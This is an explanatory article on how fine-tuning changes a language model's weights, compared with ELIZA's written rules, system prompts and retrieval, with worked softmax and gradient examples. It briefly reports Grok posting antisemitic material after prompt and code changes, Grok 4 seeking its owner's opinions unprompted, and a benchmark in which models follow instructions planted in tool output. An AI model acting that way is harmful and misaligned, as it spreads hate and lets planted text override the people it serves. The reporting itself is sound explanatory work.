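# How fine-tuning changes a language model: adjusting numerical weights instead of editing written rules

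## What a language model stores and what fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained machine-learning model. In a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, it changes some of the billions of stored numbers that the model uses to compute each next word, without adding any written instructions. An algorithm compares the model's output with feedback, such as an example answer or a score, and adjusts the numbers slightly so that some next words become more probable and others less.

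AI companies fine-tune to turn a general text predictor into an assistant, and other developers fine-tune the result again for a trade, a language or a house style. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, holds more than 3 million public models. Developers have built over 170,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), though some of those are probably compressed or converted copies rather than fine-tunes.

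### A program made of rules

The older way to make a computer hold a conversation was to write the rules down. Joseph Weizenbaum did this at MIT in the 1960s with a program named ELIZA, whose best-known script imitates a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, printed rules like these:

- `(0 YOU 0 ME)` → `(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)`
- `(YOURSELF = MYSELF)`

The left half of the first rule is a pattern. A 0 stands for any number of words, so the pattern matches any sentence with "you" in it and "me" at the end. "It seems that you hate me" splits into four pieces: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The right half is a template, and the 3 in it marks where the third piece goes, so ELIZA prints "What makes you think I hate you". The second rule swaps one word for another wherever it appears.

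Changing the second 0 in the pattern to a 1 makes the pattern match only when there is exactly one word between "you" and "me". The sentence about hating still matches, but "It seems you hate and love me" no longer does, so ELIZA has to try another rule. Anyone who can read the notation can predict this before running the program, and can see that rules for other keywords will behave as before.

Keywords can also carry a rank. "I know everybody laughed at me" contains two possible keywords, "I" and "everybody". Without ranks, the program uses the earlier one and replies with something like "You say you know everybody laughed at you". If "everybody" has the higher rank, the reply becomes "Who in particular are you thinking of". Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because people who talk about "everybody" or "always" usually have a particular person or event in mind. So the rule-based program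 also contains a number, but a person chose it for a reason he could state.

Weizenbaum revised the script in the same piecemeal way. The web history *Joseph Weizenbaum (1923-2008)* compares an early printout of the script with the published version. Most of the keyword rules stayed the same, but he reworked a few, such as those for "was" and "I". The program's behaviour is also repeatable. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that the original code, run again after some sixty years, reproduced the conversation printed in 1966 in all but two places.

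Like ELIZA, a language model consists of a program and a separate data file. Weizenbaum kept ELIZA's script apart from the program, so the same program could run a Welsh or a German script. The largest keyword dictionary he had tried held about 50 words. A language model's file is far larger and contains no rules that a person wrote.

### A short program and a large file of numbers

The program that runs a language model can be very short. *microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, trains and runs a small language model in 200 lines of Python. Karpathy remarked that the rest is "just efficiency". His model produces invented first names, one letter at a time. An entry in the International Obfuscated C Code Contest is a tiny C program that, according to the contest's page, runs Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which can converse in several languages and write code. The user first has to download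 a separate file of about 7 gigabytes.

That file holds the model's *weights*, or parameters, which are the numbers that determine what the model computes. The C program contains instructions to look up, multiply, add and compare numbers, but nothing about French or politeness. Given a different weights file of the same shape, the same program produces different text.

### From a prompt to the next word

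Suppose a language model is writing a comment on a student's essay and has so far written "Your essay is". It produces the next word in a fixed order of steps.

A language model first cuts text into *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that it reads and predicts. Each token has a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. Karpathy's model has a vocabulary of 27 tokens, the letters of the alphabet plus a marker for the start of a name. Commercial models typically have tens or hundreds of thousands. Common words tend to be single tokens, so "Your essay is" would probably make three. Rare strings are split into smaller pieces. In a teaching example from the University of Virginia, the nonsense word "anana-bay" becomes "an", "ana", "-" and "bay".

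The program then looks up each token's row in the weights file and replaces the token with the *vector*, an ordered list of numbers, stored there. Large models use long vectors. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, represents each token with 7,168 numbers, according to the engineering paper *GC-MoE K3* (2026).

The vectors then pass through the layers, often several dozen of them. In most layers, an attention step first mixes information between positions, so that the vector at "is" also depends on "essay" and "Your". A feed-forward step then reworks each vector separately. Both steps consist mostly of multiplying vectors by matrices, which are grids of weights. To compute each output number, the program multiplies every input number by its own weight and adds the results. Between multiplications, it passes the numbers through a fixed curve. Without these curves, a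 series of matrix multiplications would be equivalent to a single one, and the extra layers would add nothing.

Kimi K3 illustrates the scale. Its feed-forward weights are divided into blocks called experts. At each feed-forward step, a small matrix scores 896 experts for the current token, and the program runs the token through the 16 with the highest scores, along with two others that it always uses. With the dimensions given in *GC-MoE K3*, each of the 896 experts has three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072, or about 33 million weights in total. The 896 experts in a single layer therefore have nearly 30 billion weights.

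After the last layer, the program takes the final vector at "is" and multiplies it by one more matrix, which has a row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a raw score for each possible next token, its *logit*. A toy version fits on the page. Let the final vector have only two numbers, (1, 2), and let there be only three possible next tokens:

| Next token | Its row of weights | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
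|---|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant | (0, 1) | 0×1 + 1×2 = 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| unclear | (1, 0) | 1×1 + 0×2 = 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| long | (2, −1) | 2×1 − 1×2 = 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |

The last column comes from a formula, the *softmax*, which turns logits into probabilities that add up to one. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here the three powers of e add up to 11.107, and 7.389 divided by 11.107 is 0.665. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three logits doesn't change them. A token whose logit is one point higher than another's is always e times, or about 2.7 times, as probable. Because the probabilities add up to 1, a token can gain probability only if others lose it.

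Finally, the program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called *sampling*. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "brilliant" if the number is below 0.665, "unclear" if it is between 0.665 and 0.910, and "long" if it is higher. The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process with the longer text, such as "Your essay is brilliant", until it picks a special token that marks the end.

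The person running the model can adjust this last step without changing the weights, usually by setting the *temperature*, a number that the program divides every logit by before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the toy logits become 4, 2 and 0, and the probability of "brilliant" rises to 0.867. By convention, a temperature of zero means always choosing the most likely token.

### How many weights there are

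Developers of the largest commercial models rarely publish their size, but anyone can count the numbers, or parameters, in an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download. In July 2026, Kimi announced K3 as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. The French company Mistral followed in October with a trillion-parameter model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

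Many developers work with much smaller models. Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, became the most-liked model on Hugging Face within about a month, according to EconoTimes' *Qwen3.8-27B Reached No. 1 in Hugging Face’s Most-Liked Ranking* (2026). A model's name can mislead about its size. *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026), an entry in the TrustList software directory, lists 35 billion main parameters for that model, plus about 22 billion in lookup tables and a component for predicting several tokens at once.

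A common format, bf16, takes 16 bits or two bytes per weight and keeps two to three significant decimal digits. At that rate the files come to:

| Model | Released | Weights | Size at two bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| microgpt | 2026 | 4,192 | 8.4 kilobytes |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 14 gigabytes |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 27 billion | 54 gigabytes |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | December 2026 | about 57 billion | 114 gigabytes |
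| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 2 terabytes |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.78 trillion | 5.56 terabytes |

The actual downloads are often smaller, because developers round the weights to fewer bits. The contest program's 7-gigabyte file works out to one byte per weight. K3 also uses only a few of its experts at a time, so most of its weights are inactive for any one token. About 104 billion are active, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese explainer *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, which is under 4 percent of the total.

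### Where the numbers come from

The weights start as random numbers, so the output is gibberish at first. During *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, the program processes real text and computes a probability for each possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. For a large model, this repeats over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code.

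Karpathy's model goes through the same process on a small scale, using a list of 32,000 names. The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026) reports that its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, fell from about 3.3 to 2.37 in 1,000 steps. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next letter. A loss of 3.3 corresponds to a probability of 1 in 27, the same as guessing at random among 27 tokens, and a loss of 2.37 to roughly 1 in 11.

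The model after pretraining is called the *base model*. It continues text in ways that its training text makes likely. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Given "Your essay is", it gives high probability to the words people often write next, whether or not they would help the student.

*Fine-tuning* continues training from the weights that pretraining produced, usually on far less text and with a narrower aim. The University of Virginia lesson trains a base model with 1.2 billion weights to turn English into Pig Latin, the children's code in which "banana" becomes "anana-bay". A programmer could do most of this with two written rules, one for words that begin with a consonant and one for those that begin with a vowel. The lesson instead uses seven worked examples and six rounds of weight updates. Afterwards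 the model turns "coffee break", which was not among the examples, into "offee-cay eak-bray".

The seven examples are slightly inconsistent. In "split" only the *s* moves to the end, while in "space" the *sp* does. Someone writing rules would have to notice this and choose one pattern, whereas fine-tuning adjusts the weights toward both without anyone choosing. The lesson also prints less tidy answers, such as "offecay eakbray". It labels its outputs approximate, and they are probably illustrations rather than a record of a real run, since it sets the temperature to zero, which should make repeated answers nearly identical.

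Training changes only the numbers, and the program that runs the model stays the same. In the toy example, suppose training moves the second weight in the row for "unclear" from 0 to 0.5. The logit for "unclear" rises from 1 to 2, the same as for "brilliant". Both words now have a probability of 0.468, and "long" drops to 0.063. The student is now about twice as likely to read that the essay is unclear, although no line of the program mentions essays or candour.

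The model also uses that one weight for every other prompt. If another text leads to a final vector of (3, −2), the same change *lowers* the logit of "unclear" from 3 to 2. A changed weight can affect any text, by an amount that depends on the rest of the computation, whereas an edit to an ELIZA rule affects only the sentences that match its pattern, which a reader can identify. Some methods leave the original weights alone and train a small set of added ones, as the Pig Latin lesson does with about 20 million. The added weights enter the same sums, so they can also affect any text.

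*Post-training* is everything a developer does to a model between pretraining and release, usually several stages of fine-tuning. Lambert, a researcher who has built several open post-training recipes, says in the talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) that the term came from OpenAI and first reached a wide public with GPT-4 in 2023. Developers may keep training a model after it is otherwise ready. Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks before publishing its weights, and Stanciuc reports that its scores in coding and cyber defence went up.

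### A short history

Fine-tuning became standard for language models in 2018, when Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder published ULMFiT. They pretrained a network on Wikipedia text and then fine-tuned it to classify documents, which took far fewer labelled examples than training from scratch. OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT used the same two stages with the transformer, the attention-based design that nearly all later models share. In those years developers typically fine-tuned a separate copy of a model for each task. With InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI aimed for a single model that would follow instructions of all kinds. Lambert treats its three steps as the classic recipe: train on answers that people wrote, train a second model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the first model to score well with the second. OpenAI's human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT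 model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Developers have since extended the recipe. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made large-scale training on scored answers central to its R1 model, and in 2026 several developers began to train many specialist models and combine them into one.

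## Deciding whether to write an instruction or change the weights

Fine-tuning is one of several ways to change what a deployed model writes, and usually not the first to try. Suppose a school uses a tool that comments on students' essays, and teachers complain that it praises everything. The developer could write ordinary code that catches any comment containing "brilliant" and asks the model for another. They could add a sentence to the *system prompt*, the instructions that a program places before the user's text each time. They could have the program look up the school's marking guide and paste in the relevant page, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Or they could fine-tune the model on a few hundred franker comments.

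| Method | What the developer edits | Who can read the edit | How to undo it | Extra cost at each use | How reliably it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code around the model | A filter, a template, or a rule that picks which model answers | Anyone with the source code | Restore the old code, often within minutes | Usually tiny | Runs exactly as written, but covers only what the programmer foresaw |
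| System prompt | A passage of text | Anyone with the text, which some companies publish | Delete the line | The model processes the whole prompt every time | Varies with the model, the number of instructions and what the user asks for |
| Retrieved documents | An entry in a file or database | Anyone with access to it, and the answer can cite it | Correct the entry | A search, plus the pasted text | Good if the search finds the right passage |
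| Fine-tuning | Millions to trillions of weights | The training examples are readable, but the changed numbers don't show what they do | Load the earlier weights | None, or a little for added weights | Can be high on cases like the training examples, with possible effects elsewhere |

Code is the option closest to an ELIZA rule. It can check an answer after the model has produced it, send billing questions to one model and legal questions to another, or set the probability of some tokens to zero before the program samples. In July 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI added a check of this kind to its chatbot Grok, announcing that it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). A filter like this doesn't change how likely the model is to write the offending text.

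According to the University of Virginia lesson, a developer pays for fine-tuning once but pays for a prompt's tokens at every call. If the school tool has 1,500 tokens of instructions and writes a million comments, the model processes 1.5 billion tokens of instructions. Many providers charge less for repeated text, which narrows the difference in cost between the two methods.

A developer can also reverse fine-tuning if it has kept the old weights, as OpenAI had when it withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. But restoring them undoes everything the training did. The developer can't remove one unwanted effect by deleting a sentence, as it could with written instructions, because the weights don't contain sentences. Even when a company uses written principles to produce training feedback, that text is no longer present when the model runs.

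### How a system prompt takes effect

The program that runs the model has no step that enforces the system prompt, although the prompt looks like a rule. The program joins the system prompt and the user's message into one sequence of tokens, with special markers between them, and puts the whole sequence through the same layers.

In the earlier example, the toy model completing "Your essay is" had a final vector of (1, 2), which gave "unclear" a probability of 0.245. Adding "Be frank about weaknesses" before the essay leaves the weights the same but gives the model different text to process, so the final vector might become (1, 1). All three logits would then be 1, and the probability of "unclear" would rise to 0.333. Removing the instruction would return it to 0.245.

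No instruction could make "unclear" the single most probable word in this toy model. Its row of weights, (1, 0), is exactly halfway between the row for "brilliant", (0, 1), and the row for "long", (2, −1). Whatever the final vector is, the logit of "unclear" is the average of the other two, so it can never exceed both. Changing one weight removes this limit. If the row for "unclear" becomes (1, 0.5), a final vector of (1, 1.5) gives "unclear" a logit of 1.75, against 1.5 for "brilliant" and 0.5 for "long". Real models use vectors of thousands of numbers and rarely hit such a strict limit, but their weights still determine how much an instruction changes the output.

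The same instruction can work well in one model and badly in another. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of instructions that a model cannot follow together, such as answering in JSON, a structured data format, and answering in plain prose. Given only one instruction from a pair, every model complied at least 94 percent of the time. When one instruction was in the system prompt and the other was in the user's message, the models followed the system prompt in 10 to 96 percent of trials, depending on the model.

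The control condition put both instructions in the user's message. Moving one instruction to the system prompt raised compliance with that instruction by 45 percentage points in Google's Gemma-4-31B but lowered it by 29 points in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The program that assembles the model's input can cause part of this difference between models. For example, Gemma-3-27B has no separate slot for a system prompt, so the program adds the system prompt's instructions to the user's message, and moving the instruction made almost no difference.

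These were mostly small open models and harmless rules about format and style. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) covers a wider range. It reports that 32 model configurations followed the system prompt about 86 percent of the time when a user openly challenged it, and about 83 percent when the user asked for something that would indirectly break it. When the output of a tool, such as a web search, contained conflicting instructions, the models stuck to the user's task only about 70 percent of the time. Pasting retrieved documents into a prompt carries the same risk, since a document can contain instructions too.

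Giving a model more time to reason before it answers doesn't reliably help it follow instructions. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tested models on images combined with system prompts. More reasoning time improved compliance in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models and often reduced it in Anthropic's Claude models.

The number of instructions also matters. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 rules at once, such as word limits and required phrases. With 80 or more rules, no model produced a response that followed all of them. Even rare lapses on individual rules make full compliance unlikely. If a model follows each rule 97 percent of the time, and its lapses are independent, it will follow all 80 in about 9 percent of responses, because 0.97 to the power of 80 is 0.087. At 95 percent per rule, the figure falls below 2 percent.

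### What happened when xAI changed Grok's instructions

Grok answers users on the social network X, which xAI owns. In May and July 2025, changes to the text placed in front of users' posts had large, very public effects.

The first change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. According to xAI's statement, quoted by Platformer, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. When a user asked it to confirm the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary, it discussed attacks on white farmers and an anti-apartheid song. Grok stopped doing this within a few hours.

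xAI reversed the modification and said that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review and comment on each change, as IT-Online reports.

xAI made two overlapping changes to Grok in July. PolitiFact reports that over the July 4 weekend, xAI added lines to the published prompt telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated what it called an "upstream code path" (code that runs before the model). In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed this update for the behaviour that followed.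 The update was active for 16 hours. According to KION, the instructions that xAI identified as the problem included one describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and another telling it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering.

Grok posted antisemitic tropes and called itself "MechaHitler". On July 8, xAI froze the bot's account on X and removed the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). xAI later deleted the outdated code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt.

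The timing fits xAI's explanation, but the "politically incorrect" line was also active for most or all of those hours, so the episode can't show how much each change contributed. The instructions xAI quoted don't mention Jews or Hitler. That material came from the posts Grok was answering, from anything it looked up, and from what its weights made probable after such instructions. Publishing a system prompt helps outsiders only if it contains everything the model receives, and here code further upstream could add to the prompt.

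Less dramatic edits to the prompt had more limited effects. The New York Times asked successive versions of Grok a set of political questions. According to The Decoder, xAI's updates had moved the answers to more than half of the questions to the right by July 11, mainly on government and the economy. The answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left.

A model can also do things that no instruction mentions. The Decoder found that Grok 4, released that same month, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions, although its system prompt didn't tell it to. According to xAI, quoted by Willison (2025), the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and then looked for its maker's. xAI responded by editing the prompt, which was quick but didn't undo whatever training had produced the behavior.

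X investigated Grok again in March 2026, after the bot posted racist and offensive replies. The OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026), an entry in its register of AI incidents, describes the replies as responses to users' prompts and doesn't name a changed instruction or changed code as the cause. If neither had changed, xAI couldn't have fixed the problem by restoring an earlier version. It would have needed a new instruction, a better filter or more training.

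### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

Developers can also supply new facts through either the prompt or fine-tuning. A model can often draw conclusions from a fact in its prompt that it fails to draw from the same fact learned by fine-tuning.

The clearest example is the *reversal curse*, in which a model fine-tuned on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer when asked who or what B is. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), using 3,600 training examples and invented celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, director of the film *A Journey Through Time*. For one group of celebrities, the name always came before the description, while for another the order varied between examples.

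The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on these examples. They also tried putting the whole training set in the model's prompt, with no change to the weights. In both cases, they then showed the model descriptions of people from the first group and compared the probabilities it gave to the right name and three wrong ones. The model was right nearly every time with the facts in its prompt but almost never after fine-tuning, although guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

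This happens largely because training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of..." makes the description more probable after the name, but doesn't require the name to become more probable after the description. The score fell below chance because the fine-tuned model always preferred names from the second group, which it had seen following descriptions, so the near-zero figure partly reflects how the researchers built the test. When the facts are in the prompt instead, the attention steps can connect a description to a name that appears just before it.

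Putting the facts in the prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning in the other tests. One used a hundred comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and asked about them in reverse. Another used 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, again with invented words. In that second test, fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because the model could work out the answer from related facts. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, sometimes did worse with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning.

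Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by having a model write out rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions from the training text, then adding these to the fine-tuning data. The resulting model often matched or beat a model that had the facts in its prompt.

Two of the same researchers revisited the problem with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026). This time the model was also trained to produce random names from the list, so that every name had some chance of coming up. The fine-tuned model still couldn't go from description to name, even with 16 attempts.

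The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to teach the model to reason before answering. When asked to name a free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken, the model went through people it could recall, such as an architect, a hoverboard racer, and a novelist, and checked each one's description. This replaced a backward question, from description to name, with a series of forward ones, from name to description. Reasoning helped, but the model still did worse than when the facts were in its prompt. On a separate set of invented categories, the earlier remedy of adding written-out conclusions helped only with the facts for which the researchers had prepared conclusions.

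An independent test with real facts found a milder problem. In *MedKIT*, Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) updated five small models with 283 recent findings from cancer trials, each stating whether one treatment was superior, inferior or equivalent to another. Further fine-tuning raised accuracy by an average of 49 percentage points on the original question, 36 on a paraphrase and 19 when the question named the treatments in reverse order. Some of those 19 points may not involve any reversal, because about 43 percent of comparisons in the full benchmark found no difference between treatments, which makes the answer the same in either order. The models did about as well as before the update on open-ended comparisons and treatment recommendations. They also lost much of their gain on earlier findings as they were trained on new batches.

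Retrieval did worse than fine-tuning in this test. A keyword search raised accuracy on the original question by only 11 points, largely because the right evidence was among its top three results only about 40 percent of the time. The models also had trouble using the evidence that the search found. When Thede and colleagues put the correct evidence directly in the prompt, scores rose by 20 to 50 points on every type of question.

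The form of the training data matters too. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models on multiple-choice questions about events in 2024, after the models' pretraining had ended. Mistral-7B got 28 percent right, barely better than guessing among four options. Fine-tuning on the news text raised its score to 32 percent, retrieval to 65 percent, and fine-tuning on questions with answers to 81 percent. The last result needs some caution because two AI models wrote the training and test questions, one for each set, from the same passages. A developer could get a similar benefit by preparing thousands of questions about the facts that matter, but would have to do it again when those facts change.

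### Choosing for an output format and for a price

The University of Virginia lesson's rule of thumb is to use retrieval for knowledge and fine-tuning for skills. That is a reasonable start, but a developer should also consider how often the information will change, whether anyone needs to trace an answer to its source, how many times the model will run, and whether a program can check the result.

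Suppose an insurer wants every claim summary as JSON with the same four fields. An instruction may be enough, even though the rule of thumb favors fine-tuning for a stable way of writing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports a test in which the small model Phi-3.5-mini almost never answered in the required form without a system prompt or examples, but almost always did with a system prompt. The insurer should write the instruction first and add code that rejects malformed output and tries again. The code can also prevent invalid JSON by blocking every token that would break the format, though it can't check whether each field contains the right information.

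Fine-tuning becomes attractive if the model still makes mistakes, if the full specification runs to dozens of rules, or if the insurer processes so many claims that a long prompt becomes expensive. It is also good at learning patterns. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods by teaching 18 open models artificial languages from up to 1,024 sample strings. Fine-tuned models were generally better at telling correct strings from incorrect ones than models with the same samples in their prompts, and their results varied less from one model to another. The two methods did equally well on languages that differed from the training language.

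Fine-tuning is a poor way to update a model when a shop raises the price of a lamp from $40 to $45. The shop would have to train the model again at every price change, then test whether the old price still came up in some conversations. Even a model that had learned "the lamp costs $45" might not mention the lamp when a customer asked what they could buy for $45. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) also notes that it is hard to trace where a fact stored in weights came from.

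The shop should keep the price in its database and have the program add it to the prompt when a customer asks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists prices among the fast-changing information for which retrieval works best. If the program finds last year's catalogue, however, the model will quote last year's price, as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) warns. Looking up the lamp by its product number is safer than searching documents for similar text. The invoice price has to be exact, so ordinary code can print it without the model.

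## Calculating one weight update

Suppose the school tool's developer fine-tunes the model, and one of the franker comments in the training data begins "Your essay is unclear". After "Your essay is", the toy model gives "unclear" a probability of only 0.245. To raise that probability, the training program runs the model on the example, measures the error, calculates how changing each weight would affect the error, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. Fine-tuning repeats this cycle many times, often thousands.

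We can write out one cycle in full if the model is small enough. Let the final vector at "is" be (1, 2) again, and let the output layer have the rows below. These rows differ from those in the earlier example but produce the same logits, and so the same probabilities.

| Next token | Its row of weights | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant | (0.4, 0.8) | 2 | 0.665 |
| unclear | (0.2, 0.4) | 1 | 0.245 |
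| long | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.090 |

### Measuring the error

The usual measure of error is the *cross-entropy loss*, which also measured the progress of Karpathy's name generator. Let $t_i$ be 1 for the target token and 0 for every other token. The loss is then

$$L = -\sum_i t_i \ln p_i = -\ln p_{\text{target}}$$

The target is "unclear", so the loss is −ln 0.245, or 1.41. The loss would be 0 if the model gave the target a probability of 1, 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 at 0.01, so a confident mistake produces a much higher loss than a hesitant one.

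A real comment has many tokens, and the program calculates a loss for each one. At each position, the model's input is the earlier words of the example, not the words the model would have sampled. When the program scores the word after "unclear", the input is "Your essay is unclear", even though the model would more often have written "brilliant". Using the example's words lets the program score every position in a single run. The losses add up to the negative logarithm of the whole comment's probability, so lowering the total makes the comment more probable.

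### From the loss to the logits

A *gradient* is a list that gives, for each number the program could change, how fast the loss would rise if that number rose. The gradient on the logits has a simple form. Putting the softmax formula into the loss gives

$$L = \ln \sum_j e^{z_j} - z_{\text{target}}$$

Raising the logit $z_i$ raises the first term at a rate of $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is just the probability $p_i$. The second term matters only for the target token, where it subtracts 1. So for every token

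$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - t_i$$

or probability minus target. In the example this comes to 0.665 for "brilliant", 0.245 − 1 = −0.755 for "unclear" and 0.090 for "long". If the logit of "brilliant" rose by 0.01, the loss would rise by about 0.0067. The same rise in the logit of "unclear" would lower the loss by about 0.0076.

The three numbers add up to zero because the probabilities and the targets both add up to 1. They also get closer to zero as the model improves. Once the model gives the target a probability of 0.99, the gap is only −0.01, and the example hardly changes the weights. Training on rewards or preferences replaces the target with other kinds of feedback, but it also changes the weights through a gradient on the logits.

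### From the logits to the weights

If a weight multiplies a 2 in the final vector, raising the weight by 0.01 raises its logit by 0.02. The gradient on a weight is therefore the gradient on its logit times the number the weight multiplies. For the second weight of "unclear", that is −0.755 × 2, which gives −1.511 when the logit's gradient is not rounded first.

*Gradient descent* then moves every weight against its gradient:

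$$\text{new weight} = \text{old weight} - \text{learning rate} \times \text{gradient}$$

The learning rate is a setting that the developer chooses. At a learning rate of 0.1, the second weight of "unclear" goes from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.151 = 0.551. The full update is:

| Next token | Gradient on its row | New row | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant | (0.665, 1.330) | (0.333, 0.667) | 1.667 | 0.518 |
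| unclear | (−0.755, −1.511) | (0.276, 0.551) | 1.378 | 0.388 |
| long | (0.090, 0.180) | (−0.009, −0.018) | −0.045 | 0.094 |

The loss falls from 1.41 to 0.95. "Brilliant" is still the most likely word, but its lead is much smaller.

The update slightly raised the probability of "long", from 0.090 to 0.094, even though it lowered the word's logit. The power of e for "long" fell by 4.4 percent, but the total that the softmax divides by fell by 8 percent, from 11.107 to 10.220, mostly because the power of e for "brilliant" fell. A second update on the same example reverses the increase, giving probabilities of 0.519 for "unclear", 0.394 for "brilliant" and 0.088 for "long".

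The developer chose the target word and the learning rate, but nobody chose to change the weight from 0.4 to 0.551. Unlike the ranks in ELIZA's script, the new value has no explanation except the calculation that produced it. Later updates on other examples will change it again.

The program usually averages the gradients from a batch of examples before it changes the weights. An update that lowers the loss on one batch can raise it on the rest of the data. Most developers also use a refinement such as AdamW, which sets the size of each weight's step partly from earlier gradients.

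### Reaching the earlier layers

The six weights above belong to the output layer, but almost all of a large model's weights are in the layers before it. *Backpropagation* calculates the gradients for those earlier weights. Researchers returned to neural networks in the 1980s because backpropagation made networks with several layers practical to train.

The calculation relies on the chain rule of calculus. If a weight affects a number, and that number affects the loss, then multiplying the two rates of change gives the weight's effect on the loss. The program first finds the gradient for each number in the final vector. Before the update, the first number feeds into the three logits through the weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so its gradient is 0.4 × 0.665 + 0.2 × (−0.755) + 0 × 0.090, or 0.115. The second number has a gradient of 0.230. Lowering either number a little would reduce the loss, because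 it would narrow the lead of "brilliant" over "unclear".

Suppose an earlier layer produced the first number, 1, by multiplying an input of 2 by a weight of 0.5. The gradient on that weight is 0.115 × 2 = 0.230, so gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 would lower the weight from 0.5 to about 0.477. The gradient on the input is 0.115 × 0.5 = 0.058, which the program passes back to the layer that produced the input. Where the numbers went through a curve between two multiplications, the program also multiplies the gradient by the slope of the curve at that point. At an attention step, part of the gradient goes from the vector at "is" to the vectors at "Your" and "essay", because they contributed to the vector at "is".

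The program works through the model in this way from the last layer to the first. At each layer, it needs only the gradient from the layer above and the numbers it stored during the forward pass. All the weights in a layer share that incoming gradient, so the program calculates it once. A single backward pass gives a direction for every weight and takes at most as much computation as a few forward passes. Testing each weight separately would mean changing it slightly, running the model again, measuring how the loss changed and restoring the weight. For Qwen3.8-27B, that would take 27 billion extra runs for one update.

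### Why other prompts change too

Other prompts use the new rows too. Suppose "Your report is" produces the final vector (2, 1). The update raises the probability of "unclear" after this prompt from 0.272 to 0.387, although the training data contained nothing about reports.

The size of such a shift follows from the update rule. If $h_u$ is the final vector of the training prompt and $h_o$ that of another prompt, the logit of token $i$ on the other prompt changes by

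$$\Delta z_i = -\text{learning rate} \times (p_i - t_i) \times (h_o \cdot h_u)$$

Here the probabilities and targets are those for the training prompt. The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions of the two vectors and adding the results, so (2, 1) and (1, 2) give 2×1 + 1×2 = 4. The larger this sum, the more of the update carries over.

| Final vector | Overlap with (1, 2) | "unclear" before | "unclear" after |
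|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), the training prompt | 5 | 0.245 | 0.388 |
| (2, 1) | 4 | 0.272 | 0.387 |
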